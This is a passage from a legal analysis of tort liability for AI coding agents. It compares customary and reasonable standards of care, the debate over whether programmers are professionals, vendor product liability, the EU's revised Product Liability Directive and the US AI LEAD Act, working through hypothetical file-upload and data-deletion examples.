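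Choi stresses that customary care may demand either more or less than a jury would, because the profession decides how much care is required. Ordinary negligence leaves that decision to the jury, but it already expects more of people with more skill. *Operational Agency* (2026), for example, describes a "reasonable AI developer" standard that compares developers with a prudent expert in their field, and a jury could apply it without deferring to anyone.

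Medical law has begun to move away from custom. In May 2024 the American Law Institute approved a Restatement of medical malpractice law (*Torts: Medical Malpractice Is Approved*, 2024). Under Section 5, quoted in *a new standard of care for medical liability* (2025), a doctor must show the skill and knowledge that comparable doctors would consider competent in a comparable situation. Custom informs this standard but does not determine it, according to UNLV's casebook chapter *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, a 2025 medical journal article, adds that juries can sometimes override a customary practice that falls short of contemporary standards. States will adopt the Restatement at different speeds, if at all, and many courts still rely heavily on prevailing practice.

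### The T.J. Hooper and Bolam

The best-known American case on custom outside the professions arose from another shipping accident. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the coast from Virginia to New York. They passed a safe harbour at the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, a gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tows had put into the breakwater, and the masters who testified had received that morning's forecast or a similar one. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard no forecast because their radios, which belonged to them and not to the tugs' owner, did not work.

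The tugs' owner pointed out that the trade had not generally adopted radios, and that only one company supplied them. Hand (1932) rejected this defence in *The T.J. Hooper*. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

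Hand found that the trade had no custom on radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, so he did not need to condemn the whole trade. In such a case, he held, a court can at least say that those who thought the device necessary were right. This less famous part of the opinion may matter more for coding agents, since developers also disagree about which precautions they need.

English law gives professionals more protection. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures when his doctor gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. Krook considers how this test would apply to AI developers and adds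 that the accepted practice must withstand logical scrutiny. The House of Lords established that requirement in 1997, but judges seldom reject expert opinion on this ground.

If *Bolam* had governed the tugs, their owner could have called as witnesses other owners who sailed without radios. A judge might still have rejected their evidence, because it is hard to give a logical reason for doing without a cheap device that warns of gales. English courts also apply *Bolam* to skilled work outside medicine, so an English programmer, unlike an American one, would not first have to prove that programming is a profession.

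### Why American courts exclude programmers

*Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (Tobey, 2018) reported that American courts had almost universally rejected claims for software malpractice. In an early case, *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey saw no reason to impose greater liability for technically complex work. The court apparently assumed that a professional standard would be a higher one.

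The leading case is *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), which arose from a contract between a software company and a hospital. Judge Wolin listed what distinguishes a profession from a business: extensive formal training, a licence, a code of ethics stricter than the standards of the marketplace, a system of discipline, and a duty to put social responsibility before money. Programmers have no compulsory licence, and no professional body can stop a bad one from working. Courts still reason this way. In *CBH Medical, P.C. vs. Merit Systems, LLC et al* (2022), a New York court dismissed a malpractice claim because the state does not require project managers to have a licence or extensive formal education.

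Choi traces this list of traits to early twentieth-century sociologists who were trying to describe the "gentlemanly" professions. Later sociologists criticised the list for having no theory behind it and for protecting occupations that already had high status. It also fits the history badly, because doctors and lawyers had little prestige when courts first applied malpractice rules to them, and their systems of education and ethics were still taking shape.

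Choi is probably right that a licence does not explain why a court should defer to someone. But licensing gives a court a practical way to decide whose customs count. Anyone can call themselves a software developer, including someone who has never written a line of code without an agent.

### Choi's argument for deference

Choi (2020), in *Software as a Profession*, proposes a different test, which depends on the nature of the work. Choi now teaches at the University of Colorado and has advised the American Law Institute on its AI liability project since 2025, so American courts may eventually encounter his ideas through that project. He would have courts defer to custom when three conditions hold:

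- practitioners have to use a lot of judgement, because the science of their field is uncertain;
- bad outcomes are inevitable as a result;
- society needs the service even though it sometimes goes wrong.

Fewer doctors would treat patients who are likely to die, and fewer lawyers would defend people who are likely to lose, if juries could find fault after every bad outcome. Barbers do not need protection from such verdicts because they rarely injure anyone. Electricians do cause fires, but they largely agree about how to prevent them, so a jury can fairly judge an electrician who ignored a safety principle. Keeping tigers is dangerous and uncertain, but society can manage without it. Choi adds that courts can stop deferring to a profession when the conditions for deference weaken, as some have done with architects and engineers.

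He argues that software development meets all three conditions. Any complex system contains undetected errors, however carefully its developers designed and tested it. Testing cannot prove that no errors remain, and developers lack good measures of how well they have tested. One common measure, the share of the code that the tests run, is a poor guide to how many faults the tests find. Developers therefore rely heavily on intuition and trial and error.

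The invented figures from the last section show why hindsight is a problem. If 2% of sensitive changes contain an access flaw and a careful reader catches half of them, 1% of the changes that a careful company reads and releases will still be flawed. A jury sees only the one that a thief found, with an expert pointing to the missing line, which can make the flaw seem easier to catch than it was. Evidence about what competent developers usually miss would help to correct that impression. But an ordinary negligence court can hear that evidence too, so hindsight is a stronger reason to allow expert testimony than to make custom decisive.

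Choi acknowledges that deference can also protect bad practitioners, because members of a profession may be reluctant to testify against each other in a "conspiracy of silence." But he argues that the realistic alternatives are worse. Full immunity would leave incompetent developers unaccountable, while ordinary negligence would make liability for software look almost random.

### Choi's doubts about AI modellers

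In *AI Malpractice*, Choi thinks the same argument is weaker for AI modellers, the people who train AI models. Conventional programmers build software from the top down, writing each line for a purpose. Modellers choose a network structure, a learning algorithm, training settings and data, and the training process produces the model. They often reuse other people's software and data, so their range of judgement is fairly narrow. They can also measure a model's error rate more easily than programmers can measure errors in ordinary code. If experts come to agree on how to do this work, courts could hold modellers to ordinary reasonable care.

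In Choi's view, that agreement does not yet exist, because modellers often choose settings that have worked before without knowing why they work. He also thinks even competent modelling will inevitably produce harmful errors. Both points favour professional status, but he hesitates because, when he wrote, society did not depend on AI services and some of the field's leaders were warning that AI might be too dangerous to develop at its current pace. It would be strange to trust an occupation to govern itself when prominent members say it cannot.

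Choi therefore prefers strict liability for now, by analogy with early aviation. The first Restatement of Torts, in 1938, classed flying as ultrahazardous, partly because pilots could not reliably control aircraft and partly because air travel was not yet common or essential. Strict liability receded as flying became safer and more common. Choi expects AI to follow a similar path, toward customary care where experts disagree and reasonable care where they agree.

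Businesses have adopted AI much more widely since early 2024, so a court that accepted Choi's test might already find that society depends on AI. The test leaves a lot of room for argument. Crootof, reviewing *AI Malpractice* for Jotwell in 2024, asks when uncertainty becomes "substantial" and when a service becomes "essential". Juries often settle vague questions like these, but judges choose the standard of care, and their choice can become a precedent that later courts find hard to change.

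Cases about coding agents would involve both software development and model training. The programmer who approves an agent's code is developing software, so under Choi's earlier article courts would judge him by custom. The people who trained the model would face strict liability, at least at first. A single missing authorisation check could therefore make the model developer liable without any proof of carelessness, while the programmer who missed it escaped liability by showing that other programmers work the same way. Choi does not discuss this combination, which would put most of the pressure to improve on the company that knew least about how the deployer would use the code.

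### Sharma's proposal for licences and self-government

Choi doubts that AI engineers should have professional status, because their field is young and has few agreed standards. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, thinks this is the reason to create a profession, whose institutions would force the field to mature.

She proposes that anyone who builds commercial AI products should need a licence. Engineers would complete standardised training, prove their competence, and follow binding technical and ethical standards that the profession writes and updates. Tribunals of fellow engineers would investigate complaints from colleagues or the public, and an engineer who fell below the minimum standard could lose the right to practise. Licensed engineers could refuse an employer's order to release something unsafe, and could share information about risks with engineers at other companies.

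Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced for hospitals in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Reviewers later found that the developers had made basic errors in training or testing the tools, and that none was ready for use on patients, although hospitals were already using some. Sharma argues that engineers who risked their licences would have hesitated to sell such tools. This is plausible, but the example supports enforceable standards more than professional self-government, because a regulator could also have required proper testing.

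Sharma's proposal would not cover the programmer in the file-upload example, because it would license the engineers who build AI and he only uses it. Extending the licence to everyone who releases software written by an agent would cover him, but it would also exclude many of the people for whom vibe coding is most useful. Existing professionals could use such a rule to keep out competitors, a danger of professionalisation that Sharma acknowledges and tries to limit. Even if a tribunal took away the programmer's licence, the 40,000 customers would still need a claim in tort to be compensated.

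### Musser's malpractice claim for clients

Musser is more concerned with who can sue. He wants to use malpractice law to avoid the economic loss rule, which bars most claims over insecure software regardless of the standard of care.

Malpractice is an exception to that rule because, according to the Restatement, clients cannot protect themselves by contract. Professionals promise careful effort because they cannot guarantee a cure or an acquittal, and clients do not know enough to judge how careful the effort was. Tort law therefore adds a duty that the contract may not contain, and courts are usually suspicious of terms that remove it. Musser sees the same imbalance in software. No developer can promise code without bugs, and customers, who usually cannot see the source code, cannot judge how carefully the developer worked.

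Professionals owe this duty to their clients and to very few others. Under the Restatement, a non-client can sue only if the professional had a financial interest in the work and did it for the benefit of a limited group that included the claimant. The claimant must also have lost money by relying on the work in a transaction that the professional meant to influence. Lawyers call a direct contractual relationship "privity", and Musser calls this slightly wider circle "near-privity". If a developer builds software for a state agency to report bar exam results, for example, the circle might include the law graduates who rely on it.

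Musser would limit software developers' liability for financial loss to the same group of people. Developers would be liable to that group for ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. Developers of open-source software, who give their code away to strangers, would not be liable for careless mistakes. Musser would also treat professional custom as only a presumption, which a jury could override in exceptional cases.

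The limit excludes many of the people whom insecure software harms. In Musser's own example, a retailer buys software to store its customers' data. If a hacker breaks in, the retailer can sue the developer but its customers cannot. In the file-upload example, the company built its own website and the customers have accounts with it, so they could at least argue that they are in privity with the developer. The company might reply that they bought some other service and never hired it to write software. If the company had paid a contractor to build the feature, the contractor would have owed a duty to the company alone. The customers would also have no malpractice claim against the vendor or the model developer. A customer's husband whose passport was among the scanned documents would have no such claim either, and he might have no contract with anyone involved.

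Musser replies that the business normally loses far more than any individual customer, so its claim is enough to deter carelessness. But there may be thousands of customers, and their combined losses can exceed the business's. Suppose that a contractor built the upload feature, and that $1 million of the $4 million loss falls on the company and the rest on its customers. A precaution that lowers the chance of the theft by one in a thousand prevents $4,000 of expected loss, but saves the contractor only $1,000 in expected liability. The contractor would still have good reason to spend $200 on reading the change, but not to spend $2,000 on another precaution with the same effect, even though it would prevent $4,000 of expected loss. The contractor's liability would match the full loss if the customers could recover from the company and the company could pass that cost on to the contractor.

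His stronger argument is that software risks are correlated. A flaw exists in every copy of a program, a hacker can attack all its users at once, and insurers find such risks very hard to cover. Any limit that protects developers from ruin will leave some victims without a remedy. Musser admits that near-privity may not be enough to protect developers from ruin, because a large vendor can have millions of direct customers.

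He also admits that malpractice law fits software imperfectly. Software development has no licensing, and its practices may vary too much for a court to identify a custom. Malpractice liability normally falls on individuals, while most developers are salaried employees of large companies. Some scholars suggest that malpractice insurance would solve this problem, but Musser is deeply sceptical because even very large companies struggle to insure against cyberattacks. He presents malpractice only as a better starting point than product liability.

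### The file-upload example under both standards

Suppose the economic loss rule does not bar the customers' claim, and the only question is whether the company was careless. Under ordinary negligence, the company would probably be found careless because it omitted the $20 test. Under customary care, the answer depends on what competent developers were doing when the company released the feature. The table compares the standards for four possible states of practice.

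| What competent developers do | Ordinary reasonable care | Strict customary care |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all test whether one customer can open another's files | Careless | Careless |
| Nearly all release a feature once the agent's own tests pass | Probably careless, because the extra test was cheap and effective | Not careless |
| Some run the extra test and some do not | Probably careless, as in *The T.J. Hooper* | Not careless if those who skip it form a respectable school of thought |
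| Nearly all run the extra test and also pay $10,000 for an outside audit of any such feature | Careless for skipping the test, but probably not for skipping the audit | Careless for skipping either |

Professional custom can also be too demanding, as the audit in the table shows. On the earlier figures, a change like this one carries a 0.2% chance of a $4 million theft, so even a perfect audit would prevent only $8,000 of expected loss. A jury could decide that the audit was not worth its price, but a court that applied customary care strictly would have to find the company careless for skipping it. The profession's members might also have an interest in keeping the custom, because they sell audits.

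*Bolam* and the 2024 medical Restatement would often produce results between those in the two columns. If nearly all developers relied on the agent's own tests, an English judge could still ask whether that practice had a logical basis. The practice would be hard to defend, because an agent that omits a check on who owns a file is likely to omit the test for it too.

Under a customary care standard, the customers would also normally need an expert to describe the custom to prove their case and, in some states, a certificate of merit before they could proceed. The cost would matter little if 40,000 people sued together, but it could easily deter a single customer who had lost a few hundred dollars.

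### Custom when practice is new

A court must establish what the custom is before it can defer to it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, 2025) provides the best evidence so far. The study observed 13 experienced developers working with agents and surveyed another 99. These developers valued agents' speed but kept control of design and implementation because they cared about software quality. They treated agents as collaborators and did not delegate to them completely. If most competent developers work this way, the programmer who approved the upload feature without reading the code fell below custom.

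The company's lawyers would reply that the sample was small and included only experienced developers, so it does not show what developers in general do. They would add that many developers let agents run with little confirmation, as the popularity of auto-accept shows. Practice also changes as agents improve, and a court must judge the company by the practice at the time of release, which may be several years before the trial. Experts for either side could probably find respectable developers who agreed with them.

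Divided practice helps the defendant under a customary standard of care, because the defendant need only have followed a minority school of thought. Hand instead counted divided practice among tugs against the defendant. His approach seems better suited to a new technology. Medicine's schools of thought usually have some experience or research behind them, but developers who stopped reading code last year because reading it was slow may have neither.

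A settled custom could also be careless. Crootof gives the example of OpenAI, which in March 2023 published an account of the harms its models might cause and its efforts to reduce them. Under ordinary negligence, a jury could decide that those efforts were inadequate. Under a professional standard, the company could answer that it was doing more than most of its competitors, and therefore more than custom required.

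Custom deserves particular distrust in software security because developers and their employers save time when they skip a review, while much of the loss from a theft falls on people who have no say in how the developers work. Patients at least deal directly with their doctors and can choose another, whereas the customers in the file-upload example could not know that nobody had read the code.

Supporters of professional status can reply that customary care means competent practice, which may be better than average practice. Choi also expects legal recognition to give professional codes more influence, since a code that reflected what good developers do would help determine who was liable. That might encourage bodies such as the Association for Computing Machinery to set clear rules for reviewing agents' work. But setting them would take time, and until then courts would defer to whatever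 developers happened to do.

A more immediate solution is to let courts override bad customs, as Musser and the medical Restatement do. But the more readily courts override custom, the less the professional standard differs from ordinary negligence, and some scholars already want to abolish the separate malpractice standard for this reason. The remaining differences would mainly be an exception to the economic loss rule and a ban on waivers, and a legislature could provide both without calling programmers professionals.

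Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for agent developers that does not rely on custom. A court would ask whether an agent's design included specific features that keep the user involved in its plans. Some agents already have related features. OpenAI's Codex, for example, isolates its work and asks for approval before certain operations. The standard would give a court something definite to examine when no custom exists, but it concerns the agent's design, so it would not settle how carefully a programmer must review the agent's output.

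### Approving code without reading it

Choi's argument applies to professional judgement, and a programmer who approves a change without opening it has not judged the code. A radiologist who studies a scan and misses a faint tumour can ask to be compared with other competent radiologists, but one who signs the report without looking at the scan has a much weaker claim to deference, even if busy colleagues do the same.

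However, the programmer may have used judgement at an earlier stage. A senior developer might study a year of changes, find that edits to wording never caused a security problem, and decide that automated checks are enough for such edits. Competent developers could reasonably disagree about this way of using limited attention, and a court could sensibly hear expert evidence on which changes other teams leave to automated checks. Nothing in the file-upload example suggests that anyone made such a decision.

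Courts can apply different standards to different parts of a professional's work. Crootof points out that ordinary reasonable care governs some mistakes even in medicine, as when a pharmacist accidentally fills a prescription with the wrong drug. Omitting an authorisation check is closer to that kind of mistake than to a difficult diagnosis. Programmers agree that customers should not be able to read each other's files, so there is no professional disagreement for a court to respect. Choi excludes electricians from professional status for much the same reason. Even a court that accepted Choi's general argument could judge this omission by ordinary care and keep customary care for harder questions, such as how to divide a large system into parts that limit the damage from a break-in.

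The argument for deference may weaken if agents improve so much that competent developers rarely read code. That could be reasonable, because a human reader would find little that automated checks had missed. But courts defer to doctors because doctors understand medicine better than jurors do. Developers who no longer read code could claim the same advantage only if they understood the checks that had replaced their reading and could explain why those checks were good enough.

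## The case for holding the sellers of coding agents liable for defects

Supporters of vendor liability want agents that write code with fewer flaws, because a deployer's review can catch a flaw only after the agent has written it. They would treat a coding agent like a car or a power saw, so that anyone harmed by a defect in it could sue the company that sold it. In the file-upload example, the customers would argue that the vendor should pay because a well-designed agent would have included the authorisation check, or at least tested for it.

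### What the vendor controls

The vendor chooses the agent's default settings, including whether it asks before deleting anything and whether it checks its own code for security flaws. Many users never change these defaults. The vendor can also learn from every customer's failures. A company whose agent omits an authorisation check discovers one mistake, but a vendor that hears the same complaint from forty companies knows that its agent has a weakness and can correct it for everyone with one update.

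Some precautions are worthwhile for the vendor but not for any single customer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vendor has 10,000 customers. Even after taking cheap precautions, each has a 0.5% chance per year of losing live data to a mistaken command, at an average cost of $1 million. A filter that holds destructive commands until a person confirms them would prevent 80% of these losses, saving each customer an average of $4,000 a year. A customer that would have to spend $20,000 a year to build and maintain its own filter is therefore not careless to go without one. The vendor could supply the filter to everyone for $2 million a year and prevent $40 million of losses. But if only the customers that deploy the agent can be liable, neither they nor the vendor has a legal reason to build it.

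The US government made a similar argument about software in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy. A speaker in the Federalist Society's *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem*, a webinar on the strategy, quoted the strategy's view that responsibility belongs with those "most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes", not with end users. According to DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), many advocates of liability see a market failure in which buyers cannot judge how secure software is and its makers pay little if it turns out to be insecure. Professional programmers can judge a coding agent's work better than most people can judge software, but vibe coders who have not learned to program cannot.

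A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects to saying that AI models "go rogue" or "escape", because the public may then overlook the people responsible. Supporters of vendor liability see an agent that deletes a database as a product that failed.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect, which the American Law Institute set out in its 1998 Restatement on products liability. A car with a cracked brake pipe has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from its design. If the brakes on every car of that model are too weak, the model has a design defect. A car can also be defective because its maker failed to warn drivers about a risk they would not have expected.

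| Kind of defect | Possible example in a coding agent | Can the vendor escape liability by having been careful? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | A corrupted update disables the confirmation step for some customers | No |
| Design | The agent never asks for confirmation before deleting live data | Usually, if no reasonable alternative design existed |
| Warning | The vendor knows that the agent often omits authorisation checks and does not tell users | Usually, if the vendor could not have foreseen the risk |

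Only liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict, so plaintiffs would want to classify a coding agent's flaws as manufacturing defects. They could compare each run of the agent to a car coming off the production line, and argue that a run that omits an authorisation check is a defective unit. Under this argument, if 2% of sensitive changes contained such a flaw, the vendor would be liable for the harm from every flawed change, even if no company could build a better agent.

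Courts will probably reject the comparison to a manufacturing defect. Every customer uses the same model, and that model wrote both the flawed change and the 98% of changes that were correct, so its tendency to make mistakes is part of its design. Most claims against vendors will therefore be about design or warnings.

### The reasonable alternative design

Under the 1998 Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks, and if leaving that alternative out made the product not reasonably safe. Courts decide what is reasonable with a risk-utility test, which compares the safety that the alternative would have added with its cost and with any loss of usefulness. In simplified form, the alternative is reasonable if

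C + U < ΔP × L

where C is the cost of the change, U is the usefulness that the product loses, ΔP is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the harm.

The filter for destructive commands would cost the vendor $2 million a year. If its interruptions also cost each customer $500 worth of time, or $5 million in total, the filter would cost $7 million altogether and prevent $40 million of losses, so an agent without it is defective. The agent would not be defective merely for failing to ask before every command if asking would prevent 90% of the losses, or $45 million, but waste $10,000 of each customer's time. That stricter control would cost at least $100 million.

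This is the Hand formula with an extra term for usefulness. Like negligence, design liability depends largely on what the vendor could have foreseen and which precautions were worth taking, even though lawyers call it strict. But unlike in negligence, the claimant does not have to identify anyone at the vendor who behaved carelessly, and every commercial seller in the chain is liable for a defect, including sellers who could not have discovered it. A vendor that builds its agent on another company's model would therefore be liable for a defect in the model, although it did not train the model and may have no way to inspect it.

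States also disagree about whether claimants must show an alternative design. Keating (2024), in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?*, observes that a Restatement is supposed to present existing law, which is difficult when fifty states each make their own. In California, *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) lets claimants show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. If they show the latter, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Shifting the burden of proof in this way would help people who sue AI companies, because the companies hold most of the data on how often their models fail.

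Plaintiffs already plead both tests against AI companies. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit by the parents of Zane Shamblin, a young man who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot was less safe than consumers expect, that safer designs were feasible, and that OpenAI failed to warn users about psychological dependency. The consumer-expectation test would probably help plaintiffs less in a coding case. California courts reserve it for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and jurors have little experience of how often an agent should get access control right.

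### Applying the test to a coding agent

Customers who claim that an agent writes insecure code by default need to propose a specific alternative design. In the file-upload example, they could propose that the agent write and run a cross-account test whenever it creates a feature that displays stored customer files. The vendor might answer that it did not know what the company was building, but the agent had access to the programmer's instruction and the surrounding code, and the vendor could have designed it to respond to them. If the vendor sold a security checker as a paid extra, it would also struggle to argue that the alternative was infeasible.

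National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that AI may not suit this analysis, because no one programmed a model to produce any particular output. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model makes the choices it does. This would be a serious obstacle if claimants had to point to a faulty line in the model, but many safer designs for a coding agent involve the ordinary software around the model, such as confirmation steps, restricted permissions and automatic tests. Experts can also compare two versions of an agent by giving each the same thousand tasks and counting the flaws.

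Counting flaws can prove that one design is safer, but it may not prove that the safer design would have prevented a particular theft. Suppose the existing agent leaves an access flaw in 2% of sensitive changes, and a better set of security instructions would lower this to 1.2%. Out of every five flaws, three would have occurred anyway. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided, and here the chance is only 40%. If p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one, and the better design adds no new flaws, the claimant needs

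(p₀ − p₁) / p₀ > 1/2

so the alternative must cut the error rate by more than half. A vendor could leave out an inexpensive improvement that would prevent two thefts in every five, and no individual victim could prove that it mattered. The cross-account test avoids this difficulty because it would certainly have caught the missing check.

A claim that the agent should have asked for confirmation is easier to prove. The claimant can show that the agent sent a command to delete live data, that no person approved it, and that someone would have stopped it if asked. The vendor's best answer is that users approve such requests without reading them, which is sometimes true. A filter could require the user to type the database's name before the agent deletes it, which is harder to do without thinking.

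Marketing can strengthen either claim. A vendor that advertises an agent as able to work unattended for hours can hardly say that it did not foresee unattended use. A warning in the manual to review all output may also carry little weight, because the vendor told customers the opposite in its advertisements. In any case, the 1998 Restatement does not let a seller substitute a warning for a reasonably safe design. A buyer who relied on a specific promise, such as Cursor's promise that its agent had guardrails against destructive commands, could also sue for breach of warranty without proving a design defect.

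### Sharma and Zipursky's defect model

Sharma, who proposed licences for AI engineers, had earlier argued with the tort scholar Benjamin Zipursky that product liability was the right model for insecure software. Their 2023 article *Who's Afraid of Products Liability?* responded to the Biden administration's plan for a federal law on software liability. Lawfare, which published it, summarises it as arguing that product liability has the "flexibility and sophistication" to support such a law. According to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023), they preferred product liability to negligence because it would give companies better incentives to improve security, deal better with the complex legal issues, and help bridge a gap in knowledge. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, likewise favours product liability for AI because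 it concentrates on defects in the products.

The customers in the file-upload example must prove different things under the two models. A negligence claim over the unread change depends on what a careful reader would have noticed. Under a defect model, the product would be the company's upload feature, the defect would be the missing authorisation check, and the alternative design would be the same feature with the check. Because the check would have stopped the thief, it would not matter how observant the programmer was or whether an agent wrote the code. The customers could inspect the software, or hire someone to do so, without reconstructing what happened in the company's office.

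The model leaves some difficulties unresolved. *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things* lists the reasons many commentators doubt that product claims over insecure software can succeed: the economic loss rule, the complexity of software design, and the criminal who comes between the flaw and the harm. The economic loss rule is the most serious, because it applies to product liability as well as to negligence. Sharma and Zipursky were writing about a new statute, which could set the rule aside, but a court applying their model under existing law probably could not. Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* adds that warranty, negligence and product liability would all face essentially the same question of how flawed software has to be before its maker is liable. That question is easy to answer for a missing authorisation check, but much harder for a subtle flaw that appears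 only when two programs run together.

Musser objects to proposals that make developers liable for vulnerabilities but not for other bugs. Such a law could have applied to the Ukrainian company whose accounting software carried NotPetya, even though the company almost certainly could not have stopped a state-backed attack. It would not have applied to CrowdStrike, which critics accuse of cutting corners on its faulty update. Musser also expects developers to rush out badly tested patches for minor vulnerabilities, because they would be liable for the vulnerabilities but not for damage caused by the patches. A defect model for coding agents could avoid this problem by covering all dangerous defects, including those that lead an agent to delete data without any attacker. But broader coverage would expose vendors to more of the ruinous liability that Musser fears, because modern product law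 protects everyone who later acquires the product, not just its first buyer.

### Whether software is a product

In the United States, product liability applies only to products, which the 1998 Restatement defines mainly as tangible goods, excluding services. Courts have also distinguished between an object and the ideas it contains. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product, though it suggested in passing that software that fails to work as designed might be one.

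In recent cases, courts tend to examine individual features. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother alleged that a chatbot had led her son to take his own life. The company argued that the chatbot was a service, but the federal court in Florida treated it as a product for the purposes of her claims because the allegations focused on specific design features, according to National Law Review. The court also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In 2023, a federal court in California had similarly examined each challenged function of social media separately. That same year, a California state court instead dismissed a design claim because it considered Facebook, as a platform that connects users, more like a service.

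In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI over psychological harm from ChatGPT. The proceedings are officially called the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but in its filings OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service". None of these cases is about a coding agent, and each involves death or illness, so the economic loss rule did not bar the claims.

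The feature-by-feature approach would probably help some victims of coding agents more than others. The lack of a confirmation step is a specific feature of the vendor's software and is the same for every customer. Code that an agent writes to order is more like a contractor's work, which the law treats as a service. The customers in the file-upload example would do better to argue that the agent lacks an automatic security test than that it wrote bad code.

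### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still debating. Directive 2024/2853 defines software as a product, and its recitals include AI systems and software accessed through the cloud. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a state is late, its citizens cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law consistently with it as far as they can. An agent first sold before the deadline can still come under the new rules once its maker substantially modifies it, and vendors update coding agents constantly.

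Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. A court must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, whether it keeps learning after sale, and which safety-related cybersecurity requirements apply, such as those in the Cyber Resilience Act. If an attacker exploits a defect, the maker's liability to the victim is not reduced, and the maker cannot exclude that liability by contract.

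Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier. Suppose a woman uses a coding agent to tidy up a program that sorts her family photographs, and the agent deletes the photographs. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose its relevant records. The court must presume a defect if the vendor refuses, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology's complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The vendor can then try to rebut the presumption.

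The vendor may also argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. The defence would rarely help with missing authorisation checks or hidden instructions in bug reports, since security experts know about both.

The directive is much narrower in the kinds of loss it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. According to the recitals, purely financial loss and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability.

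| Event | Compensation under the directive? |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes a person's family photographs, and there is no backup | Yes, for the resulting material loss; payment for distress depends on national law |
| An agent deletes the booking records of a business such as PocketOS | No, because the data were professional |
| A flaw in agent-written heating software causes a fire that injures a tenant | Yes |
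| A thief copies the identity documents in the file-upload example | Probably not, because the thief neither destroyed nor corrupted the data |

The directive would thus do little for the 40,000 customers, even though insecure software was one of the reasons for adopting it. Their better claim in Europe would be under data protection law, against the company that held their documents. If the thief had erased the documents instead of copying them, customers who used them privately might also have had a product claim. They could bring that claim against the company as the maker of the defective website software, although the company would argue that it was supplying a service.

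English law did not follow these reforms. It still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 directive and applies to "goods". It is doubtful whether that word covers software supplied without a physical object.

### The AI LEAD Act

The main American proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. The sponsors were mainly concerned with chatbots and children, but the bill would also cover coding agents, because the committee's copy of the text defines AI systems to include software that affects actions or decisions in "real or virtual environments".

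PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds on which a developer would be liable: failing to take reasonable care in design, failing to give adequate instructions or warnings, breaching an express warranty, and selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The first is ordinary negligence. For a defective design, the text on congress.wiki would require the claimant to prove that, at the time of sale or distribution, a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks. The bill would therefore settle the dispute over whether AI is a product, but claimants would still have to prove that a better design was possible, which is the hardest part of an American design claim.

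Deployers would face less risk of liability under the bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would treat a deployer as a developer only if the deployer substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The company in the file-upload example did neither, since it gave the agent an ordinary task. The vendor built its agent on another company's model, so a court could regard it as a deployer of that model. Even then, it would probably be treated as a developer, because turning a general model into a coding agent looks like a substantial modification. The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waived rights or unreasonably limited liability.

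Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so states could keep or add other protections. National Law Review raises a fairness concern because the bill would apply to suits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier.

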